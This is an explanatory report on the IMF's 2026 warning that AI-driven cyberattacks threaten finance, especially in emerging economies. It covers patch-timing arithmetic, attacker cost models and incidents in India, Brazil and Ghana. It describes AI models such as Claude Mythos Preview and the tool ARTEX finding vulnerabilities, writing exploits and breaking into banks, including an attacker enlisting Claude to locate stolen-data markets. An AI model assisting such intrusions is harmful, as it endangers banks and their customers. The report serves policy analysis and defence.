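# Emerging economies' exposure in the IMF's May 2026 warning on AI cyberattacks against finance

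## What the IMF said about poorer countries in May 2026

On 7 May 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published a blog post warning that AI-driven cyberattacks could destabilise the financial system. Three IMF staff members, Tobias Adrian, Tamas Gaidosch and Rangachary Ravikumar, wrote the post, *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026). Nearly all of it is about the financial system as a whole, but one short paragraph near the end is about poorer countries. The three wrote that emerging and developing economies often have more severe resource constraints and "may be disproportionately exposed to attackers targeting regions with weaker defenses". They therefore called for stronger coordination between countries, more information sharing, and more capacity development, the IMF's term for the technical assistance and training it gives to member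 governments.

They gave no figures there, and the only reason they offered was the shortage of resources. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) gave further reasons on 30 June. The same three wrote this twenty-page paper in the IMF Notes series with Marina Moretti and Mahvash Qureshi.

### The IMF and the countries concerned

Forty-four countries set up the IMF in 1944, and it now has 191 members. The IMF divides its work into three parts. It monitors members' economies and advises their governments, which it calls surveillance. It lends to countries in financial trouble, and has about $1 trillion available to lend. It also provides capacity development, which the IMF says takes up around a third of its annual spending. Cybersecurity was already part of this work before the May post. At a briefing in April, IMF officials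 said they had supported members on the subject for over eight years (*Press Briefing Transcript*, 2026).

A country's bank supervisor, not the IMF, has the power to give orders to banks. The supervisor is the central bank or agency that sets rules for banks and checks that they follow them. It can typically make a bank test its defences, report a break-in promptly, or show that it could keep working if its main technology supplier failed.

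The central bank is usually also involved in the payment system, the network and rules that move money between accounts at different banks. When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, the payment system carries the instruction and settles what the first bank now owes the second. If it stops, wages and bills go unpaid, even if every bank in the country is sound. This can happen without an attack. Adrian and colleagues cite a 2023 technical fault at the Bank of England and a February 2025 outage in the euro area's settlement services as recent operational failures that spilled into core markets.

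Emerging market and developing economies (EMDEs) vary widely. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) classes 43 economies as advanced and the other 154 as EMDEs, without applying strict criteria. EMDEs have 86.1% of the world's people and produce 60.1% of its output, measured at purchasing power parity (adjusted for differences in prices). China and India account for about 46% of the group's output. The group also includes 58 low-income developing countries, which have a fifth of the world's people and produce 4.5% of its output. Qatar, Poland, Chad and Haiti are all EMDEs. "Poorer countries" is therefore a loose description, and the word "often" in the May paragraph is an important qualifier, because what is true of Malawi's central bank may not be true of China's.

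### Software flaws and Claude Mythos Preview

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to break in or cause damage. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the vulnerability. An attacker who finds a vulnerability still has to develop an exploit for it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gives the example of an attacker who knows that a program mishandles its memory but still has to work out which inputs will crash it or make it run the attacker's own code. Finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits both used to require rare skill.

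The usual remedy is a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability. It protects only those who install it. For any given bank, the time during which an exploit exists and the bank has not yet installed the patch is its exposure window. A zero-day is the worst case, a vulnerability that attackers exploit before, or on the day, it becomes public. (Anthropic, the AI company, uses the word more broadly, for any flaw that the software's developers did not know about.)

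The immediate cause of the IMF's concern was an announcement by Anthropic on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) described a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had used to find thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, that allowed anyone who could connect to a machine to crash it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the computer.

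The model also did much of this without expert help. Anthropic reported that engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening for a way to run code on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model independently and said it did on its own what would take human professionals days. According to Adrian and colleagues, AISI found that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

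Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. The model has since had successors, and in October the company was offering Claude Mythos 5.1 to security teams that qualified.

### The argument of the post

The post's general argument rests on two premises. The first is that advanced models cut the time and cost of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and attackers can do both faster than defenders can patch. The second is that many institutions use the same software, cloud services, and payment and messaging networks. An attacker who finds a weakness in a widely used product may be able to strike all the institutions that run it at once, so failures that would once have happened separately could happen together.

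Very large losses from a cyberattack could leave a bank short of cash or raise doubts about whether its assets still exceed its debts. If several banks are in trouble at once, customers may lose confidence in others too. Banks that need cash may also have to sell assets quickly, known as a fire sale, which drives down prices for other holders of those assets.

The IMF's May 2026 warning gives three reasons why AI cyberattacks concern financial authorities as well as technicians. The risks are systemic, because the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses can scale up so quickly. They cut across sectors, because finance relies on the same digital infrastructure as energy, telecommunications and public services. They are also concentrated, so a weakness does more harm where many institutions depend on a few software platforms, cloud providers or AI models.

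The IMF also saw some protection against these attacks. In May, the strongest AI tools for attack were not yet widely available, and closed software written for the financial industry was harder to target than open-source code, which anyone can read. The IMF expected both protections to weaken quickly as models spread and leaks occurred. It therefore advised assuming that some attacks will succeed, and investing in stopping them from spreading and in recovering fast. It also wanted defenders to use AI to detect intrusions and to find flaws before software is released.

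None of this is specific to EMDEs. A bank in Frankfurt relies on shared software as much as a bank in Nairobi does, and arguably more. The link to poorer countries must be the cost of the remedies. The three authors conceded that controls to contain an attack are "often costly and complex", and that defensive AI helps only institutions that invest in integration, governance and human oversight. If that is right, a country short of money and specialists would face the same faster attacks with only some of the better defences. This reading would explain the paragraph on EMDEs, although the authors did not state it.

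### From April to June

Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, had warned about cyber risks before the post appeared. In an interview broadcast on 12 April, printed in CBS News' *Full transcript* (2026), she said that the world could not protect the international monetary system against massive cyber risks, and that "time is not our friend on this one". The interviewer had asked about an urgent meeting that week, at which the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve discussed Mythos Preview with Wall Street leaders. CBS News' *IMF chief concerned about cybersecurity risks posed by Anthropic's AI model Mythos* gives the background. Georgieva called for cooperation because, she said, the same problem could easily turn up in other parts of the world. She spoke at length about poor and vulnerable countries in the same interview, but only in relation to energy prices,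 and did not say that they faced greater cyber risks.

The post of 7 May added the claim about unequal exposure. Georgieva went further in June, when she presented the IMF's annual assessment of the eurozone in Brussels. The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos* reports her argument that rich countries must find a way to help poorer ones protect themselves, because attackers would exploit any big weakness in such a connected system. She also reminded governments that patching costs money and that they must budget for it.

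The Note of 30 June then gave the matter a section of its own, under the heading "The Global Security Divide and EMDE Exposure". Adrian and colleagues treat the main danger as one of scale: AI lets attackers use familiar methods faster, more often and against more targets. They count the security divide among five structural weaknesses, next to the dual use of AI for attack and defence, the concentration of providers, gaps in oversight, and the difficulty of governing frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). In that section and in their recommendations they name five ways in which EMDEs may be worse off:

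- Their institutions often have fewer resources for defence. Even when the maker of a global product issues a patch promptly, banks may be late in installing it, for want of capacity or of routine security upkeep.
- Their supervisors have less capacity to oversee outside providers, to have banks tested under realistic conditions and to respond quickly to an incident.
- They have less access to the most advanced defensive tools, which may stay in the hands of a few firms and countries.
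- They rely more on small vendors for bespoke software, meaning programs written for one institution or a small market. Such vendors can be slow to produce patches, and the exposure window grows.
- They depend more on external service providers and have more single points of failure, components whose breakdown stops everything that relies on them.

This argument is better than the one in May, and somewhat different. The May sentence is about attackers who look for weak regions. The Note's section on EMDEs, which does not mention such attackers, starts from the premise that EMDEs and advanced economies have "similar exposure" to globally shared infrastructure. On this account a flaw reaches everyone alike, but countries differ in how long it stays open and how well they cope afterwards. Showing that attackers prefer weakly defended countries would require data on where attacks land, adjusted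 for how much there is to steal, while showing that EMDEs take longer to fix flaws would require patching times by bank, or at least by country. It could easily turn out that only one claim is true. Attackers who want the largest sums may keep to rich countries, and a bank in a poor country that is slow to patch would then be vulnerable without being attacked very much.

Bespoke software can both protect its users and expose them. In May the IMF listed closed, industry-specific programs among the buffers because they are harder for an attacker to study. The June Note still accepted that AI is less effective against bespoke systems, but also linked them to slow patching and long exposure. An unusual program may be hard to break into at first and hard to repair after a breach, and the balance would then shift against its users as attackers' tools improve. Neither text establishes how far it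 has shifted.

### The standing of the two texts

Press reports tended to present the May warning as the position of the IMF itself. Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026), published in Pakistan the next day, says "the lender" gave the warning in "a new report". But the warning appeared on the IMF's blog, and the IMF states that posts there give the views of their authors and not necessarily those of the institution or its Executive Board, the 25-member body that represents the member countries and oversees the IMF's daily work. The June Note has a similar disclaimer, which also covers IMF management. Neither text therefore shows that any government has endorsed the claim about EMDEs or the requests that follow from it.

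The general worry about cyberattacks is clearly shared beyond the three authors. Georgieva, who heads the IMF's staff and chairs its Board, made similar remarks in Brussels. In October, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) listed cyberattacks among three growing dangers to markets. It introduced the latest Global Financial Stability Report, the IMF's regular survey of such dangers.

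The evidence on EMDEs is thinner. Neither text gives a figure for their exposure or specifies whether "disproportionately" means relative to the size of their banks, the number of attacks, or the losses they could bear. Elsewhere in the Note, Adrian and colleagues cite measurements, such as how quickly intruders move through a network, but do not break them down by country group. The section on EMDEs cites no data, and its one footnote explains why patching might lag without showing that it does. *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026), published in Ghana by The New Statesman, relays a World Bank finding that 77% of the EMDEs with the highest financial-sector risks have weak cybersecurity capacity. That figure measures preparedness, though, and a badly prepared country may seldom be attacked. The Note's five channels are plausible, but each rests on a separate comparison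 with advanced economies, and any one of those comparisons could be wrong even if the others are right.

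## How faster and cheaper attacks affect slower defenders

AI can make attacks faster, which affects how long a bank stays vulnerable after someone finds a flaw in its software. It can also make them cheaper, which affects whether anyone thinks the bank is worth attacking. Both changes could hurt banks in poorer countries, but for different reasons.

### The exposure window

Suppose a software company discloses a vulnerability on day 0. Let E be the number of days before an attacker has a working exploit, and P the number of days before a given bank has installed the patch. The bank's exposure window, W, is then:

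W = max(0, P − E)

If the bank patches before the exploit exists, P − E is negative and the window is zero. P includes the time the software's maker takes to write the patch and the time the bank then takes to test and install it.

An example with invented numbers shows how W behaves. Bank A has its patches in place after 10 days, and bank B after 60.

| Exploit ready after (E) | Bank A's window | Bank B's window | Difference |
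|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 0 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| 10 days | 0 days | 50 days | 50 days |
| 5 days | 5 days | 55 days | 50 days |
| 0 days | 10 days | 60 days | 50 days |

As E falls from 60 days to 10, bank B's window grows by a day for every day attackers gain, while bank A stays safe. Below 10 days, quick patching no longer fully protects bank A, and both windows grow by the same amount. The gap between them stays at 50 days, the difference between the two banks' patching times. Bank A's window grows more in proportion, doubling as E drops from 5 days to 0, while bank B's grows by an eleventh.

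Adrian and colleagues write of a "widening" security divide. By this arithmetic, the divide widens only while exploits take longer to appear than good banks take to patch. Once exploits appear sooner than that, any further speedup harms quick and slow patchers equally. With a zero-day, the attacker may have the exploit before disclosure, which makes E negative, and both banks then face some days when no patch exists.

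The formula is a simplification that treats every day as equally dangerous and ignores stopgaps such as taking a vulnerable server offline until the patch is ready. Attackers also might not exploit a vulnerability before it is patched.

### How soon exploits appear

E has fallen a long way. In October, Vamvakidis and Wu reported that in more than 70% of cases so far in 2026, software providers had almost no time to patch a vulnerability before attackers exploited it. In 2021 the share was less than half as large, and providers usually had nearly 300 days. If E fell from about 300 days to about zero, banks A and B would both have been safe in 2021 but would now have windows of 10 and 60 days, respectively.

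But these figures measure how long software makers had to write a fix, not how long banks took to install it. They also count only flaws that attackers are known to have used, and attackers never use most disclosed flaws. AI cannot explain the whole change, since the comparison spans five years and Claude Mythos Preview appeared only in the last of them.

The June Note charts the same trend, with yearly data since 2018 from the website Zero Day Clock. Time to exploit is the average time between the public disclosure of a flaw and the first confirmed attack that used it, excluding extreme values. The zero-day rate is the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of disclosure. The time to exploit has fallen markedly and the zero-day rate has risen sharply. Some of this could be an effect of measurement. An attack enters the data only when someone notices and confirms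 it, so better detection would shorten the average even if attackers had not become any faster. And if the chart sorts flaws by year of disclosure, the latest averages are too low, because they don't yet include flaws such as one disclosed in spring 2026 that criminals first use in 2027.

A bigger problem for the argument about EMDEs is that E is measured up to the first attack anywhere. The first user of a zero-day may be a government's hackers, with only a few targets. A small bank in Lusaka may be in no danger until ordinary criminals also have a working exploit, which can be much later, so the relevant E for that bank is the one measured for criminals.

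There is some evidence that AI is reducing this as well. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) summarises warnings from CERT-In, India's national computer emergency team. CERT-In found attackers using AI to produce exploits for known vulnerabilities quickly, in some cases by analysing the patches. A patch shows which lines of a program its maker changed, which reveals the flaw and helps criminals attack anyone who has not installed the patch. If AI does this work in hours, criminals' E may still be falling through the range in which bank B loses and bank A does not. The claim of a widening divide is more convincing for these everyday attacks than for zero-days.

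P may be changing too. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Still, a bank has to check that an update will not break its own systems. A team that can test 20 updates a month and receives 30 will be 120 behind after a year. One update can fix many flaws, so the work grows more slowly than the number of flaws, but a bank with few technicians has little capacity for extra work.

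Meanwhile, official advice is getting more demanding. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to patch within hours and expose less to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC was responding to a test in which two AI models solved the hardest simulated network that AISI had built. A bank that patches in six hours is exposed for six hours, even if the exploit is ready on day 0. Few banks anywhere could patch every system that quickly, and bank B would have to become 240 times faster. Taking unneeded servers off the internet is much cheaper, and it also protects against flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

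It is unclear how closely real banks in EMDEs resemble bank B. Adrian and colleagues write that institutions there "may lag in patching", but give no number of days. The 60 days in the example could be too high or too low, and some banks in Brazil or India surely patch as fast as bank A. The arithmetic shows the effect of slow patching, given the speed of attackers, but not which banks are slow.

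### Once an attacker is inside

Patching helps to keep attackers out, but after a break-in, the outcome depends on whether staff can react before the intruder does serious harm. A common measure is breakout time, the time between an intruder's first foothold and the move to other machines on the network. Adrian and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, which puts the average at 29 minutes and says that the fastest intruders needed only seconds. CrowdStrike sells protection against intruders and can time only the intrusions it sees, so the figure may not hold for banks without such a service. The average also includes intruders who didn't use AI.

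Attacks that used AI were also fast. CERT-In said AI tools cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours in a campaign against Indian targets. Many of the attacks of autumn 2026 involved ARTEX, an AI tool that criminals adopted, though its developer said it was for authorised security testing. *ARTEX Didn’t Invent New Attacks. It Ended Our Grace Period* (Ladkani, 2026), written for SMEX, a digital rights group in the Middle East, discusses the FBI's alert on the tool. In some cases, attackers gained administrator access, which lets an intruder do almost anything, in under three hours when nobody was watching.

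A Dutch case shows how much defence depends on someone watching for alerts. On 21 September an intruder, probably using ARTEX, broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a group run largely by volunteers that warns others about security holes. According to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026), the intruder got in through two previously unknown flaws in helpdesk software. Prompt patching would therefore not have helped. The institute's monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes later, but no volunteer looked at it for more than seven hours, until about five in the morning Dutch time. The intruder was inside for about 26 hours in all.

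The alarm worked, but no one was on duty. Keeping one person on duty at all times means covering 168 hours a week, which takes at least five people once holidays are included. A large bank can easily afford that, but a small one may have fewer than five security staff in total. The Netherlands is a rich country, so this weakness is associated with having few staff rather than with location. The case supports the IMF's point about resources and suggests that small institutions in advanced economies share the problem.

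### Does unusual software help?

The IMF says custom software is harder to attack but slower to patch. Adrian and colleagues also write that advanced models can find and exploit flaws in specialised or ageing code, including code in languages that few human attackers know.

These statements can all be true, because they concern different parts of the formula. Obscurity raises E, and a small, slow vendor raises P.

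To find a flaw, an attacker needs something to study. Anyone can read open-source code or buy a commercial product and take it apart. Outsiders can do neither with a program that runs only on one bank's servers, and because its vendor sends patches to only a few customers, they cannot work back from a patch to the flaw it fixes. This protection lasts only while the code stays private. If someone leaks the code or steals it from the vendor, or if part of it is in an app on customers' phones, attackers have something to study. An unfamiliar programming language might then have deterred a human specialist, but it is a much smaller obstacle to an AI model.

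Another invented example, this time counting days from when the vendor learns of the flaw, compares a standard product with a bespoke program. Attackers have an exploit for the standard product after 5 days and a bank installs the patch after 20, which leaves a window of 15 days. The bespoke program takes 120 days to patch. If attackers need 200 days to develop an exploit for it, the window is zero and the bespoke program is safer. If they need only 30, the window is 90 days, six times as long as for the standard product. The windows are equal when attackers need 105 days. As AI shortens that time, a bank using the bespoke program can go from being safer than one using the standard product to being more exposed, even if it patches as quickly as before.

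Recent break-ins suggest that attackers using AI can already get into bank-specific systems. In South Korea, a single attacker got into one bank through a service that brokers used to track loan applications, and into another through a system for employees' mobile work. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, reports that the attacker used ARTEX to find weaknesses and break into specific services. Such systems are often unique to one bank, although Coker does not say who wrote these or what the flaws were.

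In India, CERT-In found that attackers had altered business records or approval relationships and then let the normal payment process send out the money, so they did not need to break the payment software. India's cybercrime agency, I4C, blamed the break-ins on unpatched software and badly configured servers open to the internet. A bank could therefore lose money through a common flaw elsewhere on its network, even if no outsider had ever studied its payment program. Against such attacks, it would gain more from patching its ordinary software and having someone independently check every change to payment records than from a faster vendor. CERT-In listed weak checks of this kind among the causes.

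### What an attack costs and what it earns

An attacker who wants money has reason to attack when:

p × G > c

Here p is the chance of success, G is the gain from a successful attack, and c is the cost of trying. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a large bank in a rich country has a p of 2% and a G of $5 million, while a small bank in a poor country has a p of 20% and a G of $300,000. The expected gain is $100,000 from the large bank and $60,000 from the small one. If an attack costs $80,000, only the large bank is worth attacking, but if it costs $10,000, both are.

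The large bank is still the better target, with an expected profit of $90,000 against $50,000, but cheaper attacks have made the small bank profitable to attack too. A gang that could manage only one attack at a time would still choose the large bank, leaving the small one safe. AI tools weaken that protection too because, as the Dutch cyber security agency observes, one operator with such a tool can work like a team that attacks several targets in parallel.

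Attackers would leave rich countries alone only if something else changed, such as the defences of large banks. If those banks reduced p to 0.1%, the expected gain from attacking one would fall to $5,000, less than even the cheap attack costs, and attackers would turn to the small bank. The gang limited to one attack would switch earlier, once p at the large bank fell below 1.2%. The May post's description of attackers seeking out regions with weak defences is therefore most plausible if banks in rich countries get much better protection, for example from defensive AI, and banks in poor countries do not.

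Hacking is also only part of the attacker's cost, c. Thieves must launder money or find buyers for stolen data, and they risk prison. If those burdens make up $70,000 of the original $80,000, free hacking tools lower the cost only to $70,000, and the small bank is still not worth attacking. AI may reduce these other costs too, though perhaps by less. For example, the attacker in South Korea asked Anthropic's Claude to help find Korean groups on Telegram that trade in stolen data.

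The technical part of an attack can now cost very little. In a test that the Dutch agency published on 27 November, ARTEX took over a server running a two-month-old version of GitLab, a program for storing source code, in about 35 minutes and for roughly €2 of computing. (Bank B also takes two months to patch.) In another test, the tool defaced a deliberately insecure training website in a minute for less than €0.20. YAC News also reports that the agency ran only one version of the tool with one model on two isolated targets, that the 35 minutes began only once the version of GitLab was known, and that the price covers only the AI. The agency added that results in real attacks were still mixed and that existing security measures remained effective.

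On 24 November, the UK's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks, which attackers combine with cheap, capable open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC had earlier forecast that most threat groups would almost certainly turn to commercial and open-source models.

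The attacker in South Korea fits this description. The attacker mainly used an inexpensive model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with models from Zhipu AI and xAI in support. ARTEX was free to download from July until its developer closed the code on 8 October, and by then people had copied it more than 12,000 times.

In May the IMF took comfort that the strongest tools, such as Mythos Preview, were not widely available, but the attackers of the autumn managed with weaker ones. The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness behind the incidents it saw, and judged that good security practice could have prevented nearly all of them. It also called the tools noisy and easy to detect for now. These findings are reassuring for well-run banks but worrying for banks that have neglected basic security, because AI tools can now find their long-standing flaws in minutes.

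Stronger tools are also spreading. AISI tested an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, and found it four to seven months behind the most capable models on cyber tasks. The lag was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If the four-to-seven-month lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, criminals could get a comparable open-weight model between August and November 2026.

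The calculation of costs and gains fits criminals best. According to HSToday's summary of its 2025 annual review, the NCSC said that criminals pick victims who are likely to pay a ransom, cannot tolerate disruption, or hold sensitive data, whatever the industry. These traits all affect how much an attack earns, and rich countries have plenty of such victims. Governments have other motives. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% had links to states. A hostile state may attack a poor country's central bank for reasons other than money, and lower costs would make that easier too.

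### Where attacks fall

Records of cyber incidents come mostly from rich countries. The IMF's *Cyber Risk* (2024), a data annex to its Global Financial Stability Report, shows that most of the incidents reported between 2004 and 2023 were in the United States. When IMF staff modeled extreme losses, they left out countries with fewer than ten records a year. Of the thirteen countries that remained, India was the only emerging market or developing economy.

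The model covers each country's largest loss in each year, relative to the average operating income of firms there. Larger economies tended to have larger losses, as one would expect if attackers target places with more money. Better telecommunications were associated with smaller losses, which gives some support to the idea that weak infrastructure makes a country more vulnerable. But the sample consists of twelve rich countries and India, so it is weak evidence about poorer countries such as Chad or Haiti.

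Figures for 2025 look similar. SCL's *The Cybersecurity Trace Brief* counts over 6,500 organisations named that year on the websites of ransomware gangs, which lock up or steal data and demand payment. The United States had 2,284, Canada 303, Germany 276 and the UK 222. Those four countries had nearly half the total, and EMDEs had less than the rest, since other rich countries had victims too. The EMDEs' share was therefore below their 60% share of the world's output and far below their 86% share of its people. However, the count covers every industry, and it omits many victims who paid quickly, because gangs mostly name those who refuse to pay.

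Under-reporting could explain much of the pattern. Banks may not report break-ins unless the law requires it and the supervisor enforces the law, and banks with weak monitoring may never detect them. If victims reported half of all attacks in rich countries and a tenth in poor ones, 100 recorded attacks in rich countries and 20 in poor ones would mean 200 actual attacks in each group. Nobody knows the true reporting rates, so the records neither rule out nor show that EMDEs suffer more attacks than are recorded.

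Both sets of figures also end before the rise in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026. For that period, only individual cases are available, from both rich countries and EMDEs. In South Korea, an advanced economy, the same attacker breached Shinhan Bank, affecting 25,000 people, and the much smaller Yegaram Savings Bank, affecting 40,000. This is consistent with the calculation that both large and small banks are worth attacking when attacks are cheap. In India, I4C reported unauthorised transactions worth tens of millions of rupees at banks, other lenders and financial technology firms. Victims elsewhere included EU bodies, telecommunications companies and governments.

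These cases fit the view that cheap attacks add new targets, and they show no sign that attackers are abandoning rich countries for poor ones. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their attacks. Known cases are a weak basis for comparing countries, though. India has one of the better-equipped cyber agencies among EMDEs, yet that agency, CERT-In, did not reveal which firms had lost money, or how much. Similar thefts in a country without such an agency might never become public.

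An EMDE could also face fewer attacks than a rich country but suffer more from each one. OECD's *Cybersecurity and geopolitical risks in financial markets* identifies a higher risk to the whole financial system in rapidly digitalising developing regions. Attack counts do not measure that risk, because one break-in at a critical company can do more damage than a hundred elsewhere.

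## How one attack could disrupt a country's banks and payments

A cyberattack on one company can grow into a national financial problem. When the company's service stops, banks that depend on it cannot settle what they owe each other, and their customers cannot make payments. Firms run short of cash, and then some banks do. Depositors who cannot reach their accounts start to doubt that their money is still there, and some try to withdraw it. The central bank has to lend to the banks, and if people convert their withdrawals into dollars, the currency weakens. Georgieva (2026) described the middle of this sequence in October in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, writing that an operational disruption at a critical node could turn into a broader shock to confidence.

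Most attacks never get that far. Early on, a second provider or another way to pay may absorb the damage. Later, the banks' own cash, deposit insurance, central bank lending and foreign reserves do so. Emerging and developing economies often have less of this protection, though the two best-known cases, in India and Brazil, both ended early.

### A provider that 300 banks shared

C-Edge Technologies, a joint venture of State Bank of India and Tata Consultancy Services, runs banking software for co-operative and regional rural banks. On 31 July 2024 the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which operates the country's retail payment systems, said it had temporarily disconnected C-Edge after a possible ransomware attack on the company. The disconnection cut off about 300 small banks from retail payments.

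The NPCI itself cut these banks off to keep the ransomware away from everyone else. An outside forensic review found damage only in C-Edge's data centre, and the NPCI restored the connection on 1 August, about a day after its announcement. Some co-operative banks had reported trouble since about 29 July. The security company CloudSEK traced the break-in to a badly configured server at another firm that worked with C-Edge. If CloudSEK is right, the attackers used a flaw for which a patch had been available since January.

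C-Edge was a single point of failure for those 300 banks but not for India as a whole. Reuters reported at the time that the banks handled only about 0.5% of the country's payment volume. In a country with a dozen banks, a provider serving half of them could easily carry most of the payments.

A bank can protect itself by keeping a second provider ready, but small banks share a provider in the first place because they cannot afford their own systems. The problem extends beyond EMDEs. The IMF blog post *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability*, which accompanied the April 2024 Global Financial Stability Report, describes a 2023 ransomware attack on a cloud provider that caused simultaneous outages at 60 US credit unions. The report's annex estimates that 50 to 60% of the IT providers used by financial firms serve them across borders, so one failure can affect several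 countries.

The central bank can be a single point of failure. In December 2023, an attack on the Central Bank of Lesotho disrupted the national payment system, leaving the country's banks unable to make transactions through it. A commercial bank cannot protect itself from such a failure by hiring another supplier. Only the central bank can maintain a backup system, and a small central bank may lack the money or staff.

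### A theft from settlement accounts

C&M Software connects smaller Brazilian institutions to the central bank's payment systems, including Pix, which most Brazilian adults use for instant payments. Each institution settles its payments from a reserve account at the central bank. In the early hours of 30 June 2025, thieves used valid credentials to send genuine-looking payment orders through C&M, and money left reserve accounts within seconds.

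BMP, which provides banking services to other companies, lost R$541 million, about $100 million. It said the thieves had accessed the reserve accounts of six institutions, including BMP. Estimates of the total loss ranged from R$800 million to more than R$1 billion. São Paulo police arrested a C&M employee who they said had given the thieves his login and other help for less than $3,000.

Backups and spare servers, which help a bank recover from ransomware, would have been no use here, because the payment system was still working and was carrying out false orders. A theft like this can also disrupt payments without first causing an outage. An institution whose reserve account is empty cannot settle the next day's payments, even if every computer in the country is running.

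Several things limited the damage. BMP said the money was its own, not its customers', and that it had enough collateral to cover the loss. Police froze R$270 million. On 2 July the central bank ordered C&M to disconnect its clients, and on 3 July it let service partly resume, with Pix available in business hours and under closer monitoring. Some institutions were without Pix for about a day, again because the authorities had intervened.

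In September 2025, after a second large theft through another provider, the central bank capped transfers at R$15,000 for institutions that connect through such providers. Under that cap, stealing what BMP lost would take more than 36,000 transfers, which gives monitoring software far more chances to detect the theft. The cap also inconveniences legitimate customers who need to send larger sums.

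Neither attack is known to have depended on AI, and the attackers apparently needed only a bribe and an old flaw. The cases are still useful because the later stages of the chain do not depend on how the attacker got in.

### Ghana in November 2026

On Friday 27 November 2026, customers of several Ghanaian banks could not use their apps or send money. Four banks blamed system maintenance and a fifth, Fidelity Bank, blamed technical difficulties, according to The New Statesman's *Ghanaian banks face service outages amid cyberattack investigations* (2026). By Sunday the central bank, the Bank of Ghana, had confirmed cyberattacks on several sectors, including finance. *Ghana warns of cyberattacks on financial system amid banking disruptions* (Greig, 2026) reports that dozens of banks were affected.

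The disruption hit instant transfers between banks and transfers between bank accounts and mobile money wallets, which are accounts people use through their phones. The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt Ghana digital payment systems and bank transfers* (2026) reports from central bank data that these two channels normally carry about GH¢91 billion ($7.7 billion) a month. In October the average transfer between banks was GH¢5,871 (roughly $500), while the month's totals imply an average of about GH¢200 ($17) for transfers between accounts and wallets. Those smaller transfers made up 6% of the value but two-thirds of the transactions, so the amount of money involved understates how many people had a payment fail.

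Ghana had a substitute, since payments from one wallet to another kept working under lower limits. Wallets handled GH¢552.1 billion in October, nearly five times as much as the two damaged channels. An attack on the wallets themselves would probably be worse, particularly in a country such as Kenya, where one company's service dominates mobile money.

The Bank of Ghana lowered daily limits on accounts and wallets. For the first time, it also set limits for mobile money agents, the shopkeepers and others who exchange cash for wallet balances. It had branches stay open longer and told banks and payment firms to install tools that block suspicious transactions.

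Some of the outage was again deliberate, since banks took some apps and internet services offline. On 3 December eight commercial banks had still not fully restored online banking. The communications minister, Samuel Nartey George, told parliament that these banks first had to meet security requirements and that all the other traditional commercial banks were back (Ghana MMA, *Cyber attack*, 2026). He also reported six arrests and denied that anyone had compromised the central bank's own systems. By 6 December the Bank of Ghana considered the attacks largely contained (The New Statesman, *Cyberattacks disrupt mobile banking and money services in Ghana*, 2026). Recovery took most banks up to a week and the last eight longer, compared with about a day in India and Brazil.

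AI's role in the attacks is less certain than the headlines suggested. The central bank's governor, Johnson Asiama, blamed "agent swarm" attacks. GhanaWeb's *BoG uncovers 'sophisticated' cyber-attack behind banking disruptions* (2026) describes these as several AI agents that each handle one part of an intrusion, share what they find, and use valid credentials to blend in with ordinary activity. But The New Statesman's *Cyber attacks paralyze digital services at several Ghanaian banks* (2026) notes that the central bank did not confirm that AI was used. The government said it knew who carried out the attacks and how, but named nobody. President John Mahama gave a task force seven days to report and was due to receive an update on 7 December (Ghana MMA's *Mahama to receive cyberattack probe update after seven-day deadline* (2026)).

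Up to early December 2026, no publicly known attack in an EMDE clearly combined the use of AI with the stoppage of a national payment channel. Ghana's attacks stopped one, but so far the only evidence that they involved AI is the governor's statement. There is stronger evidence of AI use in the thefts in India that CERT-In investigated, but they did not stop a national payment channel.

### From failed payments to a shortage of cash

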